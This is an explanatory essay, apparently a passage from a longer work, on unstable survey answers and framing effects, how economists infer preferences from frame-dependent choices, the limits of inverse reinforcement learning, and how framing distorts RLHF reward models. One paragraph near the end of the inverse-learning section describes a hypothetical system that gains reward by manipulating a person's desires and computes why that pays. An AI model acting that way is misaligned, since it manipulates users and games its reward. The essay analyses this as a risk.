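Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. Converse (1964) reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that, on a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. He estimated from roll-call votes that 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

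Even the 13 in 20 people who repeated their answer did not all have a view. If everyone either held a fixed view or picked a side at random each time, only about 6 in 20 held a view, and 7 of the other 14 repeated their answer by chance.

People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. If they had changed their minds gradually over the four years, the 1958 answers would have been the better predictor.

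Converse tested whether people either held fixed views or answered at random, using one question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. If they did, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so the correlation between switchers' second and third answers should have been 0. Those who did not switch would include both people with fixed views and people who had picked the same side twice by chance, and for them the correlation should have been 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

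That is a very close fit, but Converse picked the question because he expected it to fit best. The question was abstract, and little happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. Other questions fitted less well, and he suspected a small group of people had really changed their views on them.

Converse considered whether badly written questions explained the unstable answers by looking at people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable, so the wording seems to have been good enough for people who cared about the issue.

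In a footnote he considered the possibility that people who seemed to answer at random did care about the question but were exactly evenly torn. He thought this absurd for the question about private business, because the same wording would have had to leave one group with no doubts and everyone else exactly torn. For the other questions, he granted that the data allowed for people being torn to different degrees.

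### Answers drawn from conflicting thoughts

In a 1992 book and an article with Stanley Feldman, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller proposed that most people have reasons for taking either side of most issues. Zaller and Feldman call these reasons considerations. In their theory, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and recent events or earlier questions make some more likely to come to mind than others. The answer is then a constructed preference, though the considerations behind it may be old and sincere.

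In May 1987, a teacher told an interviewer that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher seems to have had two views, and each interview brought out one of them, though someone who saw the two answers without the reasons might conclude that the teacher had no view.

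Suppose four-fifths of a person's considerations favour more spending. If she answers from a single consideration each time, she gives the same answer in two interviews 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is close to what Converse found. If she goes by the majority of three considerations, the figure rises to 81%. Answers should therefore be steadier when people think of more considerations and when those considerations agree.

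The evidence supports the second prediction better than the first. In one half of a 1987 survey, interviewers asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered each of three policy questions, and did the same a month later. People whose remarks all pointed the same way gave the same answer both times in 87% to 96% of cases, depending on the question, compared with 50% to 59% for people whose remarks were evenly divided. However, the evenly divided group had at most 11 people per question, and some people may have been justifying an answer they had just given. In the other half of the survey, people described their thoughts before answering, and the gap was smaller, with 73% to 88% giving the same answer when their remarks all pointed the same way and 54% to 63% when they were evenly divided.

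Asking people to describe their thoughts before answering should have made their answers steadier by bringing more considerations to mind. It did not, and it may have made less informed people's answers less steady. But the comparison was unfair because only people given the ordinary version could say they had no interest in the issue. Among the less informed, 38% gave no opinion in that version, compared with 4% of those who had to describe their thoughts first. The ordinary version had therefore already excluded many people who would otherwise have answered without having a view.

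Questions can also bring considerations to mind. In a Cold War survey that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first said whether Russia should admit American reporters. If everyone had answered at random, the earlier question would have made no difference. Its effect is easier to explain if people already believed in treating both sides alike and the earlier question reminded them of that belief. But Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that reframing the question changed support on only two of four issues.

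Christopher Achen drew a third conclusion from unstable survey answers, which was that people have stable attitudes but vaguely worded questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman object that this measurement error would have to account for half or more of the variation in typical answers, and that nobody has explained what it consists of. Repeating the questions can't settle the dispute, because answers would fluctuate around a stable average whether people had stable attitudes that were badly measured or answered from a changing sample of considerations.

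### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Bets avoid the vagueness of political questions, because a person can see exactly what she might win or lose. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs such as this one:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safer bet** | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
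| **Bigger bet** | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A student who would rather play the safer bet should also ask more for it.

The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 73% of them set a higher selling price on the bigger bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Across all pairs, students chose the safer bet and priced the bigger one higher in 43% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3%. Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided split. The students also rated their preferences just as strong when they went on to reverse them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

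Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The safer bet needs almost no adjustment and the bigger bet needs a lot. On average, students priced the safer bets 7 cents below their average result and the bigger bets $3.56 above it. For the pair in the table, that would mean prices of $3.88 and $7.50.

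Someone with those prices can lose money without playing either bet. He buys the bigger bet for $7.50, swaps it for the safer one, which he would rather play, and sells that for $3.88. He has lost $3.62, and the same trades can be repeated.

In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money after careful instructions and gave each answer three times. Eleven still reversed at least one preference. When the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing how the inconsistency could cost them money. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

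In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses affected only which bet students chose, and the relative size of the prizes affected only which bet they priced higher. Someone who already knew what a bet was worth to her would consider both the losses and the prizes in either task. It seems more likely that the students worked out an answer to each question separately than that their choices showed what they really wanted and pricing distorted it.

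### An arbitrary number followed by orderly prices

If people work out a price when asked for one, an irrelevant number might influence their starting point. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

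Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a trackball. "Coherent arbitrariness" refers to this combination of an arbitrary overall price level with sensible differences between products.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one, like the person who valued a mug at between $5 and $10. Suppose someone's range is $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she could easily say yes or no. If she says yes, the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her, and her later prices follow from that answer.

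The payments people required to hear an annoying noise followed the same pattern. The researchers played the noise to 132 people and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they would require, which averaged 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer.

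The first number people see seems to matter most. In another experiment, 44 people heard three different noises, which the researchers paired with 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three numbers, but people who started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who started with 10 asked for 45.

Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first noise experiment and found a 29% gap between the two groups, about half the original and small enough to be due to chance. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) reply in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that this result was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to pull them down.

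The gap was 0.94 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.26 in the repeat, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.64. On this measure, the repeat is compatible with a sizeable effect, but not one as large as the original estimate. Measured as a percentage difference in prices, it is compatible even with an effect much larger than the original. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) also found only very weak effects for ordinary goods, but Simonsohn and colleagues report two successful repeats of the social security experiment, one of them with real decisions.

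Irrelevant numbers probably influence the prices people offer, but I would not expect them to triple offers for a keyboard. There were only 55 students, so each fifth of the sample contained 11 people.

### Whether practice uncovers a settled preference

The economist Charles Plott (1996) proposed a more hopeful explanation, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have settled preferences but don't immediately know how to act on them in an unfamiliar task. Their early answers are impulsive, but they work out what they want with practice, feedback and something at stake. If he is right, preference reversals are mistakes people make when a task is new to them.

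Some evidence fits this. Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds the lopsided pattern of reversals had disappeared. List (2003) found that inexperienced collectors of sports memorabilia tended to keep whichever item he gave them, while experienced traders swapped about as often as people with no attachment to the item would. Experience may have made the traders less attached to their possessions, or people who get less attached may be more likely to become traders.

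Prices can also settle without anyone discovering a preference. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid in groups for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered hearing it for 10 cents and others for $1. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not move closer to each other. Students received an average of 8 cents per noise in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. Someone watching only one group might have thought its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

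Higher stakes did not remove the effect either. When the noises lasted ten times as long and the payments were ten times as large, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers asked for $3.55.

A defender of Plott could fairly reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice, but the hypothesis becomes impossible to test if its defenders can always ask for more practice. The high-stakes experiment supports a better reply. People in it also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, and the social security numbers had no detectable effect on these rankings. People may have known quite well how much they disliked the noise and been unsure only how to express that in dollars.

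Even likes and dislikes are not always clear. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) report cases in which people could not tell whether an experience they had sampled was good or bad.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens when a questioner repeats or rewords a question, gives people practice or raises the stakes.

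| Change | No view | View formed while answering | Settled view that the question distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | Answers vary at random | Answers vary around an average, unless people remember their first answer and stick to it | Answers keep the same bias and vary only through slips or vague wording |
| **Rewording** | Answers show no consistent shift | Answers move towards whatever the new wording brings to mind, especially when people are torn | Answers agree under any wording that avoids the distortion |
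| **Practice** | Answers stay random until people learn enough to form a view | Answers become consistent, but at a level that depends on where people started | Answers reach the same level wherever people started |
| **Higher stakes** | More people decline to answer or look for information | People think harder, but the starting point still matters | The distortion shrinks |

Repeating a question is a weak test, by itself, of whether people have a view on it. On a question with two sides, a quarter of people who answer at random will give the same answer three times in a row. If 70% of people answer at random, as Converse's typical question suggests, these people make up more than a third of those whose three answers match. Rewording the question isn't a decisive test either. People with no view may lean towards "yes" or the first option on a list, and people with a settled view may have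 good reason to respond to a frame.

The most informative test starts people from different numbers and then gives them practice. If those who started high and those who started low end up at the same price, they have probably discovered a preference they already had. If each group becomes consistent at a different price, as in the noise auctions, practice has only made a constructed preference look settled. Ghafouri and colleagues draw similar distinctions among inconsistent ratings of AI replies.

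### Which questions get stable answers

In Converse's interviews, party loyalty was far more stable than any policy view. Among policy views, answers were most stable on race and guaranteed jobs, less stable on foreign aid, and least stable on private business. Zaller and Feldman likewise expect stable answers on "doorstep" issues, which are close enough to daily life that most people have already thought about them.

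Converse found that people with stable views on one issue often had none on another. For example, one man might care about race policy and his neighbour about foreign aid. No clear majority had a stable view on any of eight issues, and fewer than 20% had one on private business.

The same person can therefore fit a different explanation on each question. Imagine a nurse who has voted for one party all her life. She picks an answer at random when asked whether private companies should run the power grid. She wants more public spending after a bad week on the ward and less after her tax bill arrives. When asked to put a price on a quiet night shift, she names a figure close to one a colleague has just mentioned, although she is quite sure she prefers quiet shifts to busy ones.

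Unstable answers can also come from people with strong opinions. Zaller still thinks his 1992 book's account of how people answer surveys is sound, but he thinks it understates opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey. A man who gives a different answer about trade policy at every interview may still vote against any government that lets the local factory close.

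## Inferring a preference from answers that depend on the frame

Doctors, pension managers and companies that train AI models have to act on what other people want, even when those people's answers change with the wording of the question. Economists have shown that some conclusions about people's preferences follow from such answers alone, but most require an assumption about which answers are mistakes.

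### Recording the frame along with the choice

Economists usually describe a choice by listing the options and noting which one the person picked. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) add the frame, writing *c*(*A*, *f*) for the option a person picks from the set *A* under the frame *f*. In the disease problem, *A* contains the sure programme and the gamble, and *f* is the description of the outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. If a person picks the sure programme under the first description and the gamble under the second, then *c*(*A*, saved) = sure and *c*(*A*, deaths) = gamble. Other frames include the order of names on a ballot and the option that a website selects by default.

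Recording the frame with each choice can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in the choices alone. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and picks the product with the highest result. Suppose her weights are 6 for tea and 2 for coffee. She buys tea when both have the same number of advertisements, and coffee only when it has more than three times as many as tea. From her purchases alone, an observer would learn only that she buys both, but by also counting the advertisements, the observer could work out that she gives tea three times the weight of coffee.

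Concluding that she really prefers tea requires assuming that her weights measure what she wants and that advertising only distorts her choice. Salant and Rubinstein are wary of this step, because they think it takes a strong assumption to equate what people choose with what is good for them.

They also warn against treating relevant information as a frame. A matchmaker who picks one man for one woman and a different man for another is not inconsistent, because the woman is part of the outcome. The same warning applies to offers from a rival or a machine, because the source may be part of what a person is accepting.

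### Counting only choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule for drawing conclusions from such choices. One option counts as better than another only if, under any frame that counts as evidence, the person never chooses the other when both are available. By this rule, the sure programme counts as better for someone who picks it under both wordings of the disease problem, but neither programme counts as better for someone who switches.

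The rule can still settle many choices for a person whose answers vary. Suppose a student would pay at most $16 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number, and at most $56 after thinking of a high one. He would always buy it for $10 and never for $60, so buying is better at $10 and not buying is better at $60. At $30 his choice depends on which number he thought of, so the rule can't determine whether buying is better.

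Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, so nobody could use them to lead a person through a series of "improvements" back to where she started. The rule also never contradicts a choice that counts as evidence, and it settles at least as many comparisons as any other rule with that property. But it may settle very few when frames have strong effects.

To apply the rule, someone has to decide what belongs to the option and what belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses the car, so it belongs to the option. The number a student thinks of before naming a price would no longer be present if someone else bought the keyboard for them, so it belongs to the frame. The word "opponent" in the trust game is harder to classify, because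 the other player may have read it too. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people may draw this line differently, and their rule works wherever the line is drawn.

One can also settle more comparisons by discarding choices a person made while misperceiving her options. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks one option after hearing both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice she made from the spoken descriptions is the better guide. They call a choice a mistake if it was made under suspect conditions and conflicts with choices made under good ones.

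This doesn't help with the disease problem, since both versions are short and clear and there is no obvious reason to discard either. Asking people which of their two answers should count doesn't settle it. Bernheim and Rangel treat that as one more choice made under one more frame, and giving it priority would need its own justification. In the later *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim keeps the main premise but writes that he no longer agrees with all his earlier positions.

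### What the disease problem reveals about consistent choosers

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs each person's choices under several frames, but Tversky and Kahneman showed each student only one. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show how to infer the preferences of consistent choosers, the people who would pick the same option under both wordings, without knowing who they are.

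Talk of lives saved pushes people towards the sure programme, and talk of deaths pushes them towards the gamble. Suppose neither wording pushes anybody the other way. Then a student who picked the sure programme after reading about deaths would also have picked it after reading about lives saved. That was 22% of the students who read about deaths. By the same reasoning, the 28% who chose the gamble after reading about lives saved would have chosen it under either wording. The remaining 50% switch. The share of consistent choosers who prefer the sure programme is therefore

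0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 0.44

With about 150 students in each group, the margin of error is roughly 10 points, so consistent choosers could be evenly split.

Averaging the results from the two wordings gives 47%, which is close to the 44% among consistent choosers only because they are nearly evenly divided. If 45% of people always said yes to a proposal, 5% always said no and 50% switched, the average would be 70%, even though 90% of the consistent choosers were in favour. Goldin and Reck point out that a gap like this could change the outcome of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

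Their calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Each person's preference is the same under both wordings.
- The wording that a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose. Random assignment ensures this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both wordings prefers that option.
- The wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both wordings. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who take a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever is the default. If impatience leads some of them to choose against their own long-term preferences, their choices are consistent but mistaken.

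The fourth assumption can fail too. In the trust game with ChatGPT, 74% of people sent money when a human decided and 62% when ChatGPT did. Goldin and Reck's formula, applied to these averages alone, implies that 88% of people were consistent and that 70% of those preferred to send money. But about 21% sent money only when a human decided, and 9% only when ChatGPT did, so the better estimates are that 70% were consistent and that 76% of those preferred to send it. When some people switch in the unexpected direction, the formula's estimate of the share of consistent people who prefer an option is too close to one half. Whether a human or ChatGPT decides may be more than a frame, but the arithmetic is the same.

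The table shows what the disease problem's figures imply under different assumptions, leaving aside sampling error.

| Whose preferences | Assumption | Share who prefer the sure programme |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choosers | The wording pushes everyone the same way | 44% |
| Consistent choosers | The wording can push people either way | 0% to 44% |
| All students | The wording pushes everyone the same way | 22% to 72% |
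| All students | The wording can push people either way | 0% to 94% |

Even a majority that holds under two wordings may be misleading if a change of wording leads some people to choose the option and others to reject it. Suppose 60% choose an option under one wording and 55% under the other. Up to 85% of people could be switching their answers, and as few as 15% might prefer the option.

### Why the data are silent about the switchers

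The share of all students who prefer the sure programme could be anywhere from 22% to 72%, because the data do not show what the switchers prefer. 72% of students would choose the sure programme after reading about lives saved, and 22% after reading about deaths, whether every switcher preferred the sure programme or every switcher preferred the gamble. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error on both figures but would not narrow the range between them. Most students prefer the sure programme only if more than 56% of the switchers do.

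One way to narrow the range is to assume that switchers want the same things as similar people who don't switch. Suppose half of the students had studied statistics, and that the results were as follows:

| | Chose the sure programme, lives saved | Chose the sure programme, deaths | Consistent | Consistent choosers who prefer the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Studied statistics** | 52% | 32% | 80% | 40% |
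| **Did not** | 92% | 12% | 20% | 60% |

These invented figures average to the real 72% and 22%. Only 44% of all consistent choosers still prefer the sure programme, because most of them have studied statistics. But if switchers in each half share the preferences of the consistent choosers in that half, 50% of all students prefer the sure programme.

This assumption is easy to doubt. People with a lot at stake may think harder and resist the frame, so those who switch may have different preferences from those who don't, even if they have the same education. Goldin and Reck give the example of default options. If people who want to leave a pension scheme would lose more by following the default than people who want to stay, they are more likely to make the effort to choose for themselves.

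They also suggest varying how easily the frame sways people, for instance by making some of them memorise a ten-digit number first. Suppose this raised the share of switchers from 50% to 60%, while the share who always chose the sure programme fell from 22% to 16% and the share who always gambled fell from 28% to 24%. Then six in ten of the new switchers prefer the sure programme, provided that memorising the number affected only their concentration. But people who switch even without a number to memorise might have different preferences.

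### Whether switchers have a preference to find

These methods assume that every switcher prefers one programme or the other. Goldin and Reck recognise that some people will reject this assumption. Anyone who thinks switchers have no preference that should count can use the 44% figure without inferring what switchers prefer.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that much of behavioural economics makes a similar assumption without defending it. Economists often treat choices that vary with context as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. According to Infante and colleagues, this approach treats a person as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They find versions of this idea in Salant and Rubinstein's work and in Bernheim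 and Rangel's proposal to discard suspect choices.

To test the idea, they imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he may still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choice as dependent on the display as before.

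In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students received a coffee mug and named the price at which they would sell it. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Few people would defend such a gap, but neither figure is obviously the mistaken one. Infante and colleagues do accept that people who pay more than they need to for the same gas or electricity are making a mistake. Those tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and there is no similar way to rank a mug against $5.

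Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of preferences, and he wrote a comment on their paper. Their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), clarifies their target and acknowledges that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023), defenders of reconstructing preferences usually answer that they don't need an inner rational agent. A doctor can ask what a patient would choose if she understood the risks of an operation, without imagining that a perfectly rational patient is hidden inside her.

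This is a good reply when there is a specific error to correct. If the patient misread 1% as 10%, the doctor can explain and ask again. It is less helpful for the disease problem, because a student can understand both versions perfectly and still switch. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* responds to the objection about inner agents and to the related objection that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the preferences in question. Even if that defence succeeds, and people are better off when they get what they would want with full information, full information might not give them a preference between every pair of options.

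Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment may need to assign every job seeker one home, though some have two and others have none. She does so to make the model work, without claiming to have discovered where they live. Similarly, an official who had to choose a programme could assume that the switchers divide as the consistent choosers do. This is a defensible way to decide, as long as nobody presents the assumption as a finding about what the switchers want.

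The objection weakens the 44% figure much less, because that figure depends only on people whose choices agree. It also does not refute Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, though Infante and colleagues call the rule "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so much undecided.

### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot identify a person's goals, even if her choices are entirely consistent. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and tries to infer what she wants.

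Their model describes a person in two parts. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation by how well it serves her goals. The planner *p* turns those goals into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and errors. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, π, so it knows that

*p*(*R*) = π

but has to work out both *p* and *R*. This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them. Any reward function fits, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the behaviour the machine has seen.

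Each row of this table accounts for all the choices of a player who always cooperates in the Community Game and always defects in the Wall Street Game.

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To cooperate | Well, except that the Wall Street name makes her needlessly suspicious |
| To earn as much as possible | Well, except that the Community name makes her overlook that defecting pays more |
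| To do whatever the name suggests | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By reflex, in response to the name |
| To do the opposite of what the name suggests | As badly as possible, always picking what she least wants |

Watching her play more rounds would not rule out any of these, since they all predict the same moves. The problem remains even when the machine already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

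When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pair of planner and reward function. Any pair that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The pairs in the third, fourth and fifth rows come close to this minimum because each consists of the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "she wants to do whatever she does".

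A believable account takes more information. The first row would have to specify how suspicious the name makes the player and how she would behave without it, and a full account of a human being would need similar details for hundreds of biases. So a machine that looked for the simplest explanation would tend to choose one that people would not believe.

Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour also can't distinguish their goals from the exact opposites. If we reverse all the goals in any believable account and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever goals it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

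Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results about simple and reversed pairs for any programming language that can express the steps briefly. They argue only informally that believable accounts are more complex, because nobody has precisely defined a believable account. That claim seems reasonable, given how much psychologists have needed to write to describe human error.

Their poker example shows how opposite goals can lead to the same move. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She stays in. She may want money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

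If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. This check uses more than behaviour, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But one would have to know what each part of the program represented, which is much harder to know for parts of a brain.

### Which assumptions about error people accept

People guess each other's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further premise.

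Some of these assumptions are hardly controversial. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. We still assume that these visitors want to stay alive, partly because almost everyone does and partly because they would say so. Their habit of looking left, which works at home, is also a good explanation of the error.

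In the label example, we can reasonably assume that hardly anyone plays without wanting anything, cares about a game's name for its own sake, or acts to defeat her own goals. This excludes the last three rows of the table, and evidence can then help us choose between the other two. In a sequential version of the game, the player moves second, after seeing the other player cooperate. If she cooperates under both names, it looks as though she wanted to cooperate all along and the Wall Street name had made her suspicious. If she defects under both, it looks as though she wanted the money. These inferences depend on the assumptions that excluded the other explanations, which most people accept.

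Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This works well enough for careless mistakes, but under this assumption a recurring bias gets interpreted as a goal, as would happen if a system had answers to only one version of the disease problem.

People may be able to identify their own errors. The statistician Leonard Savage tried to do so with a famous pair of choices. In the first, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people choose as he did, but together these preferences violate Savage's own theory of rational choice. He redescribed the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, reversed his second preference, and felt that he had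 corrected an error.

As Infante and colleagues point out, Savage's reflections don't show that this was the only correct way to remove the inconsistency. Someone else could have reversed the first preference, or kept both and rejected the theory. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to this problem and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A person's opinion about which answer was a mistake can therefore depend on how someone presents the problem, just as her original answers did.

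People agree most readily that a choice was an error when the person got a fact wrong or had a goal that nearly everyone shares. They have much less basis for agreeing on how to weigh 200 certain survivors against a one-third chance of saving 600. We have no widely accepted assumption about error that would let us pick the right wording of the disease problem, so we can't tell which programme is preferred by people whose choice changes with the wording.

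These assumptions matter even more when the system that infers people's goals can also influence their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. Suppose a system can earn 10 points by serving what a person wants now. If it instead talks her into wanting something easier to supply, it earns 300 points if the new desire counts as her own and 5 points if it doesn't. Even if the system assigns only a 5% chance to the new desire counting, talking her into it earns about 20 points on average. With a choice like the disease problem, such a system might be able to change her preference just by choosing the wording.

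## Framing and cue effects in the feedback that trains AI systems

Developers who use RLHF usually treat people's errors as random, and the Bradley–Terry model puts that assumption into a formula. It gives each reply a score. The chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B then depends only on *d*, which is A's score minus B's:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

If the scores are equal, people pick each reply half the time. If A scores 0.5 higher, they pick it 62% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88% of the time. Developers use the formula in reverse, starting from how often people picked A and training the reward model to produce scores that would make those results likely.

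### How a frame gets into the score

The formula has no place for the wording of the question. We can add one with a term *f*, which is positive when the frame favours A and negative when it favours B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*d* + *f*)))

Suppose reply A gives specific advice with one questionable step, while reply B is safe but vague. People like A somewhat better, by 0.5. If the company asks which reply is better, people look for merits, which adds 1 in A's favour; if it asks which is worse, they look for faults, which adds 1 in B's favour. The middle column of the table gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance divided by B's, which in this model equal *d* + *f*.

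| Frame | Log-odds | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 62% |
| "Which is better?" | 1.5 | 82% |
| "Which is worse?" | −0.5 | 38% |

If a company only asks which reply is better, people will choose A 82% of the time. Its reward model will learn a difference of 1.5, because a true difference of 1.5 with no framing effect fits the answers exactly as well as a true difference of 0.5 with a framing effect of 1. If the company only asks which reply is worse, the reward model will learn a difference of −0.5 and rank the vague reply higher. Training will then steer the language model towards replies that people like less.

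If the company asks both questions and records which one each person saw, it can average the log-odds of 1.5 and −0.5 to get 0.5, the true difference. If it pools equal numbers of answers to each question, people prefer A 60% of the time, which implies a difference of only about 0.4. The estimate shrinks because the curve that converts log-odds to percentages flattens towards 0% and 100%, so the favourable frame adds 20 points to A's 62% while the unfavourable one removes 24. Pooling still puts A ahead, so it does much less harm here than asking only the unfavourable question, which would put A behind.

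Averaging log-odds recovers the true difference only when the two frames are equally strong. If asking which reply is worse added only 0.4 in B's favour, the average would be 0.8, and nobody could detect the error from the answers alone. The effect of reply order is easier to deal with because, unlike the effect of question wording, it should be symmetric. If people lean towards whichever reply comes first, swapping the replies should reverse the lean without changing its strength.

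The same calculation for the disease problem gives each wording a strength of about 1.1 and implies that 46% of students would choose the sure programme without a frame. But the model assumes that students have an underlying preference that the wording distorts, and it is disputed whether the students who switch have one.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Most preference datasets can't show how much frames matter, because the same person rarely rates the same reply twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found some evidence in two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored replies from AI systems, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs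 (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that people had good reason to make. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply to the same prompt. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues think people should rate the two requests differently in four of those pairs. In one of the four, for example, one request asks for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat than the other. By the paper's own classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who correctly rated the more harmful request higher.

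A wider search of PRISM found inconsistent scores in about 55% of roughly 44,000 pairs. That search matched prompts, so many of these may be cases where someone scored a good reply and a bad reply to the same prompt differently.

Across the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers consider equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| What both requests ask about | Average harm ratings | Ratings over 30 points apart |
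|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
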